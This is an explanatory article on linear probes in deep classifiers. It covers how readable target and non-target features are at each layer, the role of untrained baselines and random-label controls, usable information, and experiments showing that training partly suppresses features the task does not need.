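# Which features can be read from each layer of a deep classifier, and how later layers suppress them

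## Features, layers and linear probes

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It works in steps called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last list determines the class. Engineers choose the form of these computations, but training sets the numerical weights, so nobody decides in advance what the intermediate lists will contain. To find out, researchers usually use a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the numbers from a single layer to test whether some property of the input can be read from them.

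### A small image classifier

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, and telling the ten digits apart is a standard exercise for beginners. The tutorial *TensorFlow Layers* describes a typical network for this task. The input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer slides 32 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, across the image. A filter gives a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern, and a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative results with zero. With padding at the edges, this yields 28 × 28 × 32 = 25,088 numbers. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 square, which leaves 6,272. A second round of filtering and pooling follows, with 64 filters, and then a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input.

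A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one image. Together they form the activation vector h, a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The final linear classifier uses only the activation vector of the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. For each of the ten digits, it computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The scores are Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Because the scores are linear in h, the classifier can tell two digits apart only if a flat boundary separates their activation vectors. Earlier layers must perform any nonlinear transformation needed to make the digits separable in this way.

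A feature is a property of the input that takes different values across inputs. In MNIST, the identity of the digit is a feature, and so are the slant of the writing and the thickness of the stroke. The feature that the network is trained to classify is the target feature, here the digit; slant and thickness are non-target features. (Many papers also call the activations themselves "features", which invites confusion: slant belongs to the image, an activation to the network.)

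### The probe and its first results

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed attaching a copy of that final step to every layer. For layer k, with activation vector h_k, the probe is

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b),

where W and b are the probe's own. The experimenter runs images through the network, records the activations at layer k, and adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The network itself stays frozen. No training signal flows back into it from the probe, so the measurement leaves it as it was, and Alain and Bengio liken their probes to thermometers at many different locations. The linear form has a practical advantage too. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, with no inferior local minima where the fitting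 could get stuck.

A probe has to be scored on held-out images, because an early layer of a large image network can have millions of activations, and a probe with that many inputs may memorise its training examples, whatever their labels. Alain and Bengio therefore measure the loss separately on training, validation and test images. They also reduce the number of activations, for instance by averaging each channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image. A feature is linearly decodable at a layer if a probe predicts it on held-out inputs clearly better than chance, though only control experiments can show how much of a good score is due to the layer and how much to the probe.

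Researchers still use this method on networks newer than those it was built for. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on using language models to find security flaws in software, describes the typical setup as one probe after each layer, trained to predict a simple property such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

In their best-known measurement, Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each of the 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier from the mid-2010s. The classifier had been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and each probe predicted those same classes.

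| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error on validation images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 falling to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 falling to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 falling to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 falling to 0.31 |

The figure for the input is weaker evidence than it appears, because averaging each channel over the image left that probe with only the mean red, green and blue of each photograph. Those three numbers are not enough to identify a dog breed. Later probes had far more to work with, but the growing number of channels did not produce the whole trend. Of the total fall of 0.68, about 0.53 took place between blocks with the same number of channels. In a second network, Inception v3, the probes improved almost as steadily when each received 1,000 randomly chosen activations.

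The MNIST result makes it harder to credit training with what a probe finds. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before training, when its weights were still random, and the test error still fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. The first ReLU made the largest difference. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) later showed in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* that this effect is not specific to MNIST. They proved that if two bounded sets of inputs keep some minimum distance from each other, a large enough two-layer ReLU network with random weights makes them linearly separable with high probability. The required width can be exponential in the number of input dimensions when the data have no structure, but it is much smaller for structured data.

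A probe score from a trained network therefore needs to be compared with the untrained baseline, which is the accuracy of the same probe at the same layer of the same network with its random initial weights.

### Why a label becomes easier to read

There is something odd about these results. A layer sees only what the previous layer passes on, so it cannot know more about the image than its predecessor did. The exact form of this limit is the data processing inequality. If Z is computed from Y without further access to X, so that the three form a chain X → Y → Z, then

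I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, usually measured in bits. Let X be the label, Y the activations of one layer and Z those of the next. Information about the label, or any other feature of the image, then cannot grow with depth, yet the probes become more accurate in deeper layers.

A linear probe measures how accessible information is, which mutual information does not take into account. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) uses encryption as its example. An encrypted image has exactly the same mutual information with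 its label as the original, because the key restores it perfectly, but it is nearly useless to a classifier without the key.

Lecture slides by Cinar and Gaussier (2017) give an example small enough to check by hand, taken from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, and the two with label 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The example then adds a hidden layer with two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

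| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ (the label) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After one layer, the label is a linear function of the activations, but the layer has sent (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point. At the input, a probe could read x₁ perfectly. From the hidden layer, x₁ can be determined for two of the four inputs and must be guessed for the other two, so if all four are equally common, no decoder can exceed 75% accuracy. Merging the two points makes the target feature linearly readable and also removes some of the information about x₁, a non-target feature.

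A deep classifier can perform well without losing information about its input. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) showed this with ImageNet classifiers built from invertible layers, so that the input image can be computed from any layer before the final projection onto the classes. One version equalled ResNet-50's error of 24.7%, though with about seven times as many parameters. A version of roughly ResNet-50's size reached 26.7%. In this smaller network, the classes still became more linearly separable with depth, much as in an ordinary ResNet, while the network recovered validation images with a relative error of about three parts in a million. Because these layers lose no information, any rise or fall in a probe's score between them reflects a change in the information's format.

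As these two examples show, when a probe can no longer read a feature, the information may be permanently lost, like half of the information about x₁ in the XOR network, or still present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

Alain and Bengio were surprised that the improvement was so steady, because the training objective applies only to the last layer. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) partly explains this by proving that, in networks without nonlinear functions, the spread within classes relative to the distance between them shrinks at least geometrically from layer to layer.

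### Simple and complex features

A linear probe can read some features directly from the input. The average colour of an image, for example, is a weighted sum of its pixels. Other features, such as XOR, need at least one nonlinear layer first. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, use this contrast to define a feature's difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract it. Their artificial data consists of 32-bit strings. The first 16 bits carry an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carry a hard feature that requires an XOR computation.

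For natural photographs nobody knows the smallest sufficient network, so Fel and colleagues used a graded measure that depends on one trained ResNet-50. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer and asked how early in the network linear probes could read each of them. For a feature z of an image x and a network with n layers, the complexity is

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

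where f_ℓ(x) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and I_V is the improvement in prediction that a linear probe gains from seeing it. A feature that is readable from the start scores low, and one that emerges only at the end scores high. Detectors for the colours of grass and sky came out as simple, while ears and curved shapes came out as complex. Since all 10,000 candidates came from the penultimate layer, the collection leaves out anything that the network had made unreadable before that point.

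In both approaches, a simple feature is linearly readable from the input or an early layer, and a complex feature only after several nonlinear steps. The two kinds of feature still differ after a network has learned both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classifies an easy and a hard feature of the same input, both without error on new data. The easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for about 5%, even though both are fully decodable.

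### What happens to the other features

Alain and Bengio's curves track the label, the one feature that training rewards. They pointed out that a probe can also be fitted to other labels, to test whether a layer holds information about any chosen factor. For most factors, the result is hard to predict. For example, training neither rewards nor directly penalizes a digit classifier for keeping the slant of the writing readable. When Hermann and Lampinen reviewed the literature in 2020, they found theoretical work suggesting that deep networks compress irrelevant information away, but also experiments in which such information remained decodable. They described the open question as whether this information is "suppressed, or just ignored". Answering it requires distinguishing three situations.

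**Decline with depth.** Suppose a probe reads slant with 90% accuracy after the first layer of a trained digit classifier and with 60% at the penultimate layer. Comparing these layers can't show that training taught the later ones to remove slant, because accuracy can also fall with depth in an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen saw this in AlexNet, an older image network, with random weights. Their images showed a large letter composed of small copies of another letter. Probes identified either letter with over 60% accuracy at the last convolutional (filtering) layer, where chance was 4.3%, and accuracy then dropped through the fully connected layers. The drop may be partly because those layers had only 95 units each, but Hermann and Lampinen left the effect of width for later work.

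A feature is **suppressed** at a layer if it is less decodable there after training than before. Suppose slant is 60% decodable at the penultimate layer of the trained digit classifier. If it is also 60% decodable at that layer of the untrained network, training has not suppressed it there, however steeply decodability declines across the layers. If the untrained figure is 80%, training has lowered decodability by 20 points. A feature is enhanced if training makes it more decodable.

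A feature can be readable in the activations and have no effect on the output. ResNet-50's final classifier turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 scores, so the activation vector can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. A feature that varies only along those directions doesn't affect the network's scores, but a probe, which has its own weights, can read it perfectly. Probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern of activity a representation only if the content can be reliably decoded from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. Testing the second condition requires experiments that alter the activations.

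The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse a network. A new final classifier can use slant if the penultimate layer still encodes it and the old classifier ignored it, but not if earlier layers have erased it.

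## How a layerwise probe is run and what its score can show

A test for suppression compares a probe's accuracy before and after the classifier is trained. Both accuracies must be measured the same way, because the choice of images, the number of activations and the probe's settings all affect the result.

### From labelled images to a held-out score

The experiment starts with inputs labelled for each feature of interest. Hermann and Lampinen built a set of 100,000 artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Every combination appears in 100 versions that vary the shape's position and angle. The features must vary independently across the set, because if most triangles were red, a probe could score well on shape by reading colour. Hermann and Lampinen therefore fitted their probes to images with uncorrelated features, even when they had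 trained the network on images in which shape and colour were correlated.

Next, the experimenter records the activations at each layer to be probed. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, each photograph yields a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers. The first layers of Inception v3 produce a few million, and Alain and Bengio note that a single probe on them can take up several gigabytes, more than the whole network. To reduce the number of inputs, they consider averaging channels, keeping a random subset of the activations (the same one for every image), or learning a projection onto fewer dimensions. They advise against the projection because its matrix may need even more storage than the probe.

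To choose the probe's training settings, Hermann and Lampinen tried six learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the probe's weights, and six strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained a probe with each of the 36 combinations for 250 passes through the data and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation images. This search makes comparisons between layers fairer, because a single fixed setting might suit some layers better than others. The highest validation accuracy is slightly inflated, because the chosen settings may have done well partly by luck on those images. Testing the chosen probe once on a third set of images avoids this bias. Much of the bias should also cancel when comparing trained and untrained networks that went through the same search.

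A score means little without something to compare it with. The lowest bar is chance, which is 14.3% for seven equally common shapes but 80% for slant if 80% of the digits lean to the right, since a probe could always guess "right". The next is the untrained baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds an upper reference point, such as the accuracy of a separate network trained to predict the feature directly from the input. If such a network reads slant with only 85% accuracy, then 83% from a probe is a very good score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a November survey of interpretability research, also calls for results from several random seeds and data splits.

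### Random labels as a control

None of these comparisons shows how much of a probe's score comes from the layer and how much from the probe itself. With enough weights and enough data, a probe can learn a feature from almost any activations that still distinguish one input from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using language data. Their probes take activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into an activation vector, and predict the word's part of speech from 45 tags.

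For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they exist only in the experiment. A probe can get them right in new sentences only by identifying the word and applying the tag it memorised in training. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

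| Activations | Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Random layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

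On ELMo's first layer, the large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one at tagging parts of speech, but it also learned nearly all the random tags, so the higher score is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags. Hewitt and Liang could raise selectivity by shrinking the hidden layer, adding weight decay or training the probe on fewer sentences, but only at some settings. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably help.

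The linear probe for part of speech is less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and hardly better there than on layers with random weights. It is also much worse at memorising random tags from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use the identity of the word as a clue to its part of speech, and that this clue is easier to read close to the input. A small fall in accuracy may then reflect the loss of this shortcut, so the accuracies alone don't establish that the second layer weakens the part of speech or that training did almost nothing for it. The same thing could happen in an image classifier. If random layers keep individual inputs more distinct than trained layers do, a probe for a non-target feature would lose a shortcut after training, and the feature would seem suppressed.

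*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks in this form because random tags look nothing like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal way to solve the control task is pure memorisation. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

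Random labels for images must also attach to something that recurs. If every image had its own random label, even a powerful probe would score at chance on new images. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) attaches them to position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, on average by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For Hermann and Lampinen's images, a comparable control would give each combination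 of shape, texture and colour its own random label.

### Usable information

Accuracy counts correct answers and ignores how confident the probe was. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that includes confidence and states which decoders are allowed. Let X now stand for the activations, Y for the feature, and V for a family of decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average of −log p that any decoder in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct value after seeing X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that do not see X and know only how common each value is. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

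I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V consists of linear probes, H_V(Y|X) is the cross-entropy of the best linear probe, so fitting a probe in the usual way estimates it. Fel and colleagues' complexity score uses this linear version. If V contains every possible decoder, I_V equals mutual information.

A linear probe can improve with depth because the network's nonlinear layers do part of the decoding. Suppose a layer computes t(X) from X. Any decoder f on t(X) gives a decoder on X that computes t and then applies f. When V contains every decoder, it contains this combination too, so t(X) allows no prediction that X did not already allow, a result known as the data processing inequality. When V contains only linear probes, it usually excludes the combination, because t is nonlinear. A linear probe on t(X) may then make predictions that no linear probe on X could make. A purely linear layer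 cannot help in this way, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

In practice, the experimenter has only N labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from these examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N).

Here B bounds the size of the log-probabilities, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is larger for richer families, which therefore need more data for the same precision. R serves much the same purpose here as accuracy on random tags does in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

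### An example with two random bits

Usable information can rise and then fall within a network small enough to check by hand. The input is two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is "a AND b". The first layer passes on both bits and adds a third unit, c = ReLU(a + b − 1). The second layer keeps only c, which is all the classifier needs because c equals the label. The non-target feature is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 for half of the inputs, so chance accuracy is 50%.

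| Layer | Activations | Best linear rule for XOR | Best decoder of any kind | Mutual information (bits) | Usable by linear probes (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | a, b | 75% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| First layer | a, b, c | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer | c | 75% | 75% | 0.31 | 0.31 |

At the input, a linear rule can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by predicting 1 unless both bits are 0. A nonlinear decoder gets all four. In the first layer, a + b − 2c equals the XOR exactly, so a linear rule is enough. In the second layer, c = 1 occurs only for the input (1, 1), where the XOR is 0. The other three inputs all produce c = 0, and the XOR is 1 for two of them and 0 for the third. No decoder can distinguish these three inputs, so the best it can do is guess 1 for all of them. When c = 0, 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the XOR remain. This happens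 in three of the four cases, so the second layer retains 1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.31 bits of information about the XOR.

The score of 75% thus has two different causes. At the input, all the information is present, but a linear rule can't use it. In the second layer, more than two thirds of the information has been permanently lost.

An ordinary probe would not find the 75% rule at the input. Experimenters usually fit probes by minimising cross-entropy, as in logistic regression, and for XOR on the raw bits the minimum lies at zero weights. Neither bit alone predicts the XOR, so the fitted probe gives every input a probability of one half and its accuracy stays at chance. The linearly usable information at the input is therefore zero, even though a 75% rule exists. A plot of measured accuracy would run from 50% to 100% and back to 75%, and the input would look worse than the second layer despite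 containing all the information.

Probe accuracy on the XOR falls from 100% to 75% with depth, but whether training suppressed the XOR depends on how well a probe could read it from the same unit with random weights. The second layer's single unit could have carried the XOR perfectly, with weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the first layer's activations, but it would have lost part of the label.

### What can fake a fall in decodability

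Barez and colleagues list comparing layers as one of the appropriate uses of probes. But the layers of a real network also differ in ways other than the information they carry.

Layers can also differ in width, and a narrow layer can lower a linear probe's score without losing information. Suppose the second layer of the two-bit network computed a + 2b instead of c. This number is different for each of the four inputs, so no information is lost. But the XOR is 1 for the two middle values and 0 for the lowest and highest, so the best linear rule is again only 75% accurate. Narrowness may also explain part of the drop across Hermann and Lampinen's reduced AlexNet layers, which had only 29 units each for the coloured shapes. The untrained baseline has the same widths, so comparing against it accounts for the direct effect of width. However, training could still cause a narrow layer to lose features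 that a wider one would have kept.

Pooling can have a similar effect. Averaging each channel over the image removes most information about where things are, so a probe for a shape's position tends to do badly afterwards. ResNet-50 does this averaging just before its final classifier. The network really does lose the information there, but the loss comes from the architecture and would occur with random weights too. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained ResNet-50, probes identified the letters with roughly 25% accuracy before this step and slightly lower accuracy after it. If the experimenter does the averaging instead, to keep the probe small, the layer still holds the information and the drop in score is an artefact of the measurement.

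Too little training data harms a probe's results more at some layers than at others. With 10,000 images, a linear probe could usually memorise arbitrary labels from the 100,352 activations before ResNet-50's pooling step, but not from the 2,048 activations after it. Too little data can also make a feature look suppressed when it is still readable. If training the classifier leaves slant readable but makes it a much smaller part of the variation in a layer, a probe may need more examples to find it.

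The amount of data used to train a probe can determine whether the network's own training appears to matter. Hewitt and Liang describe an experiment by Zhang and Bowman (2018) that compared trained and untrained language networks. Probes trained on the full dataset read parts of speech almost equally well from both. With less data, probes did much better on the trained networks.

Weight decay can also affect a probe's score. If a later layer carries slant at a tenth of its earlier amplitude, a probe needs weights ten times as large to read it equally well, and the penalty becomes a hundred times as large because it grows with the square of the weights. At a fixed strength of weight decay, the probe therefore fits less well, and slant looks less decodable although its format has not changed. Rescaling the activations or choosing the strength separately for each layer can reduce this effect.

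### What a nonlinear probe adds

When a linear probe's score falls, a nonlinear probe, usually a small network with one hidden layer, can help show whether the feature was lost or only changed format. If the nonlinear probe can predict the feature on held-out inputs, the information is still in the activations in some form. In the two-bit network, such a probe would score 100% on a + 2b and 75% on c, while a linear rule scores at most 75% on either.

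The difference can be large for features stored in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features are each 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, and a single unit holds their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, with errors only when both features are 1. If p is 5%, these decoders explain about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are.

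Sometimes a linear probe fails because the experimenter chose the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) had the probes distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer. The colour of a piece follows from its owner and whose turn it is, but combining the two requires an XOR, which a linear probe cannot compute.

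The drawback of a nonlinear probe is that it can compute a feature that is not explicit in the layer, or memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang found an extreme example when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random control. A simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task. The nonlinear probe's advantage may be partly genuine, because after Hewitt and Liang tuned both kinds of probe for selectivity, a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers was still 1.8 points more accurate than the bilinear one.

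According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues favor using the most powerful probe available. Apart from sampling error, a probe's held-out performance can only underestimate the mutual information, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. But mutual information never rises with depth, so a probe close to ideal would do at least as well on the raw input as on any layer, and its scores could not show what the earlier layers had made easier to read. An experimenter who suspects a loss therefore needs both linear and more powerful probes, fitted to the same data. In one of their checks, Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the same 2,048 examples.

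*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short a message could convey the feature's values to someone who already has the activations. The probe's complexity adds to the length, so a feature that only a complex probe can extract gets a worse score than one that a simple probe extracts equally well.

With either kind of probe, failure is weak evidence that a feature is absent. A nonlinear probe may have too few units or too little data, and no probe of practical size could read an encrypted feature. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of the method. In the two-bit network, we can be certain that information is lost only because we can see that three inputs share the same activation.

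### From a score to a claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1, representation | The activations encode something about the feature | Some decoder beats a predictor that ignores the activations |
| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the feature | A decoder of that kind recovers its value within a set tolerance |
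| L3, identification | The direction that encodes the feature is known | A method recovers the direction itself from activations |
| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations | The network behaves the same after the swap |
| L5, causal deployment | The network uses the feature | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation of the computation is correct | It predicts the results of new interventions |

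A successful probe supports a claim at L1 or L2. For the XOR in the two-bit network, the input meets L1 but fails L2 if decoders must be linear. The first layer meets both. The second layer meets L1, since 75% accuracy is better than chance, but it fails L2 at any strict tolerance because no decoder can explain more than a third of the XOR's variance from that layer.

Suppression, as measured with linear probes, means that a feature becomes harder to read linearly. The linear score can fall even when no information about the feature is lost, and a probe for a suppressed feature can still score far above chance.

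A good probe score does not show that the network uses the property. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, but changing the activations along that direction sometimes has no effect on the output. A probe can also succeed on a property that was useless during training. Belinkov describes testing this with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained language networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the networks' activations.

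## Controlled experiments: features the task does not need

Hermann and Lampinen tested what training does to features unrelated to the label, using artificial images whose features vary independently. They trained networks to classify one feature and probed for all of them before and after training.

### The images and the networks

Each Trifeature image is 224 by 224 pixels and shows one shape, such as a triangle, with a texture and a colour. The shape sits inside a 128-by-128 square at a random position, and the shape and texture are rotated independently by random angles of up to 45 degrees in either direction. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart, so texture is a local feature, while shape extends over much of the image. Researchers still use these images, as in *SynCo* (2026), which pairs them to test how models combine information from two inputs.

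Navon images are large letters composed of small ones. Hermann and Lampinen treat the large letter as the shape and the small letter as the texture. Combining 26 large letters, 25 different small letters for each, and five positions gives 3,250 images.

For each task, Hermann and Lampinen held out three values of every non-target feature for validation, and they repeated this with five different splits. For example, a colour classifier might never see squares, triangles or circles in training and then have to name the colours of those shapes in validation. Seven values of each Trifeature feature remain for training, so chance is 1/7, or 14.3%. For the Navon images, 23 letters remain, so chance is 4.3%. A Trifeature training set has only 3,430 images, an average of ten for each of the 343 combinations of seven shapes, seven textures and seven colours.

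This design prevents a network from succeeding by memorising combinations. It may also bias the result slightly towards suppression. Hermann and Lampinen trained each network for 90 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, whose answers probably depend little on the non-target features.

Hermann and Lampinen used two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet normally distinguishes 1,000 classes and has 4,096 units in each of its two hidden fully connected layers. They shrank these layers roughly in proportion to the number of classes, to 29 units for Trifeature and 95 for Navon. They then probed the last few layers of each network.

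### What random weights already make readable

| Network | Layer | Activations | Colour, untrained | Navon letters, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Last convolutional layer, after pooling | 9,216 | 100% | Over 60% |
| AlexNet | First fully connected layer | 29 or 95 | Lower | Lower |
| AlexNet | Second fully connected layer (penultimate) | 29 or 95 | Lower still | Lower still, but above chance |
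| ResNet-50 | Last convolutional layer, before pooling | 100,352 | 100% | About 25% |
| ResNet-50 | After pooling (penultimate) | 2,048 | 100% | Slightly lower |

Before any training, probes could read every feature well above chance. In both networks colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture, and this order held at all three AlexNet layers. Probe accuracy for all three features fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers.

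It is hard to say why the features come out in this order, because colour differs from texture in several ways at once. For instance, colour fills the whole shape and looks the same at any angle. The NeurIPS meta-review of Hermann and Lampinen's paper listed two remaining concerns, the lack of control over feature difficulty and whether the results carry over to real-world settings such as ImageNet.

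In a follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) used strings of bits as inputs, which allow better control. One bit was the easy feature. Even when their small four-layer network had random weights, a linear probe on its penultimate layer read that bit with at least 98% accuracy. So random layers can carry a simple feature almost intact to the end of a network, at least when there are few layers and they are wide enough.

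Hermann and Lampinen suggest that how well a feature can be decoded before training might predict how much of it survives when the network learns a different task. If so, one could estimate which features a network is likely to keep by training only probes on the untrained network.

### What training changes

Training made the target feature more readable in both networks and on both sets of images, except where a probe could already read it perfectly. After training, probes read it with high accuracy from every layer tested. Non-target features became less readable than in the untrained network, but probes still read them with above-chance accuracy. In AlexNet, as before training, they were easiest to read at the last convolutional layer and became harder to read with each fully connected layer.

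Shape, for example, was harder to read from a layer of a trained texture classifier than from the same layer with random weights. This kind of difference is the evidence of suppression. Hermann and Lampinen had asked whether networks suppress irrelevant information or just ignore it, and they concluded that, for these images, training partly suppresses it.

The comparison has two small flaws, which appear in the methods section of the *Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"*. Trained networks received images normalised by the mean and standard deviation of their training data, while untrained networks received unnormalised images. The baseline therefore comes from slightly different inputs, and shifting every pixel value changes which randomly weighted units are active. Hermann and Lampinen also chose the probe settings differently. For trained networks, they picked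 the settings with the best average over the five networks from the five splits. There is no such average for an untrained network, so luck probably inflates its best score slightly more, which would exaggerate suppression.

Neither flaw affects the comparison between two trained networks. Shape is easier to read from a shape classifier than from a texture classifier, whatever the baseline. But the claim that training made shape harder to read from the texture classifier does depend on the baseline, so a drop of a point or two would be weak evidence for it.

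Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations, without probes. For each layer, they measured the difference between a network's responses to each pair of images as one minus the correlation between the two activation vectors. They then correlated the resulting tables across networks. Two shape classifiers had a similarity of 0.62 and two texture classifiers 0.41, while two untrained networks also had 0.62. Networks trained on different features resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. This would be expected if each network starts from a representation that contains both features, then strengthens its own target and weakens the other's. But this measure mixes all features and can mostly reflect the easiest one, so it is weaker evidence than the probes.

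In later experiments with the same images, Hermann and Lampinen let a second feature correlate with the label, which brings the features into competition.

### How much depends on the width of the layer

AlexNet's last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers to a layer of 29 or 95 units. The untrained baseline has the same narrow layers, so it controls for the direct effect of this reduction in width. Training also made non-target features harder to read in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, which kept all of its 2,048 units, so suppression does not require narrow layers.

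A 29-unit layer has enough room, in principle, for all three features. The seven values of each feature, each with its own average position, span at most six dimensions, so three features need no more than 18. A narrow layer might still increase the suppression of features the task does not need, because training only rewards the layer for carrying the target, and units used for other features leave fewer for it. Hermann and Lampinen did not vary the width, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

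The untrained baseline also depends on width. In a simulation from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) transformed two random numbers with a fixed set of 256 random waves and passed the result through a small ReLU network with random weights. The wider the network was, the better a linear probe recovered the original numbers. At about 100 units, the probe's accuracy was almost perfect and matched that of a trained network. The threshold would be different for image textures, which are more complicated than two smoothly varying numbers. Still, non-target features in a full-width AlexNet would probably start from a higher baseline than in one with 29 units. Probe accuracy for those features could then drop further during training, but the wider trained layer could also retain more information about them, so it is unclear whether the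 measured suppression would grow or shrink.

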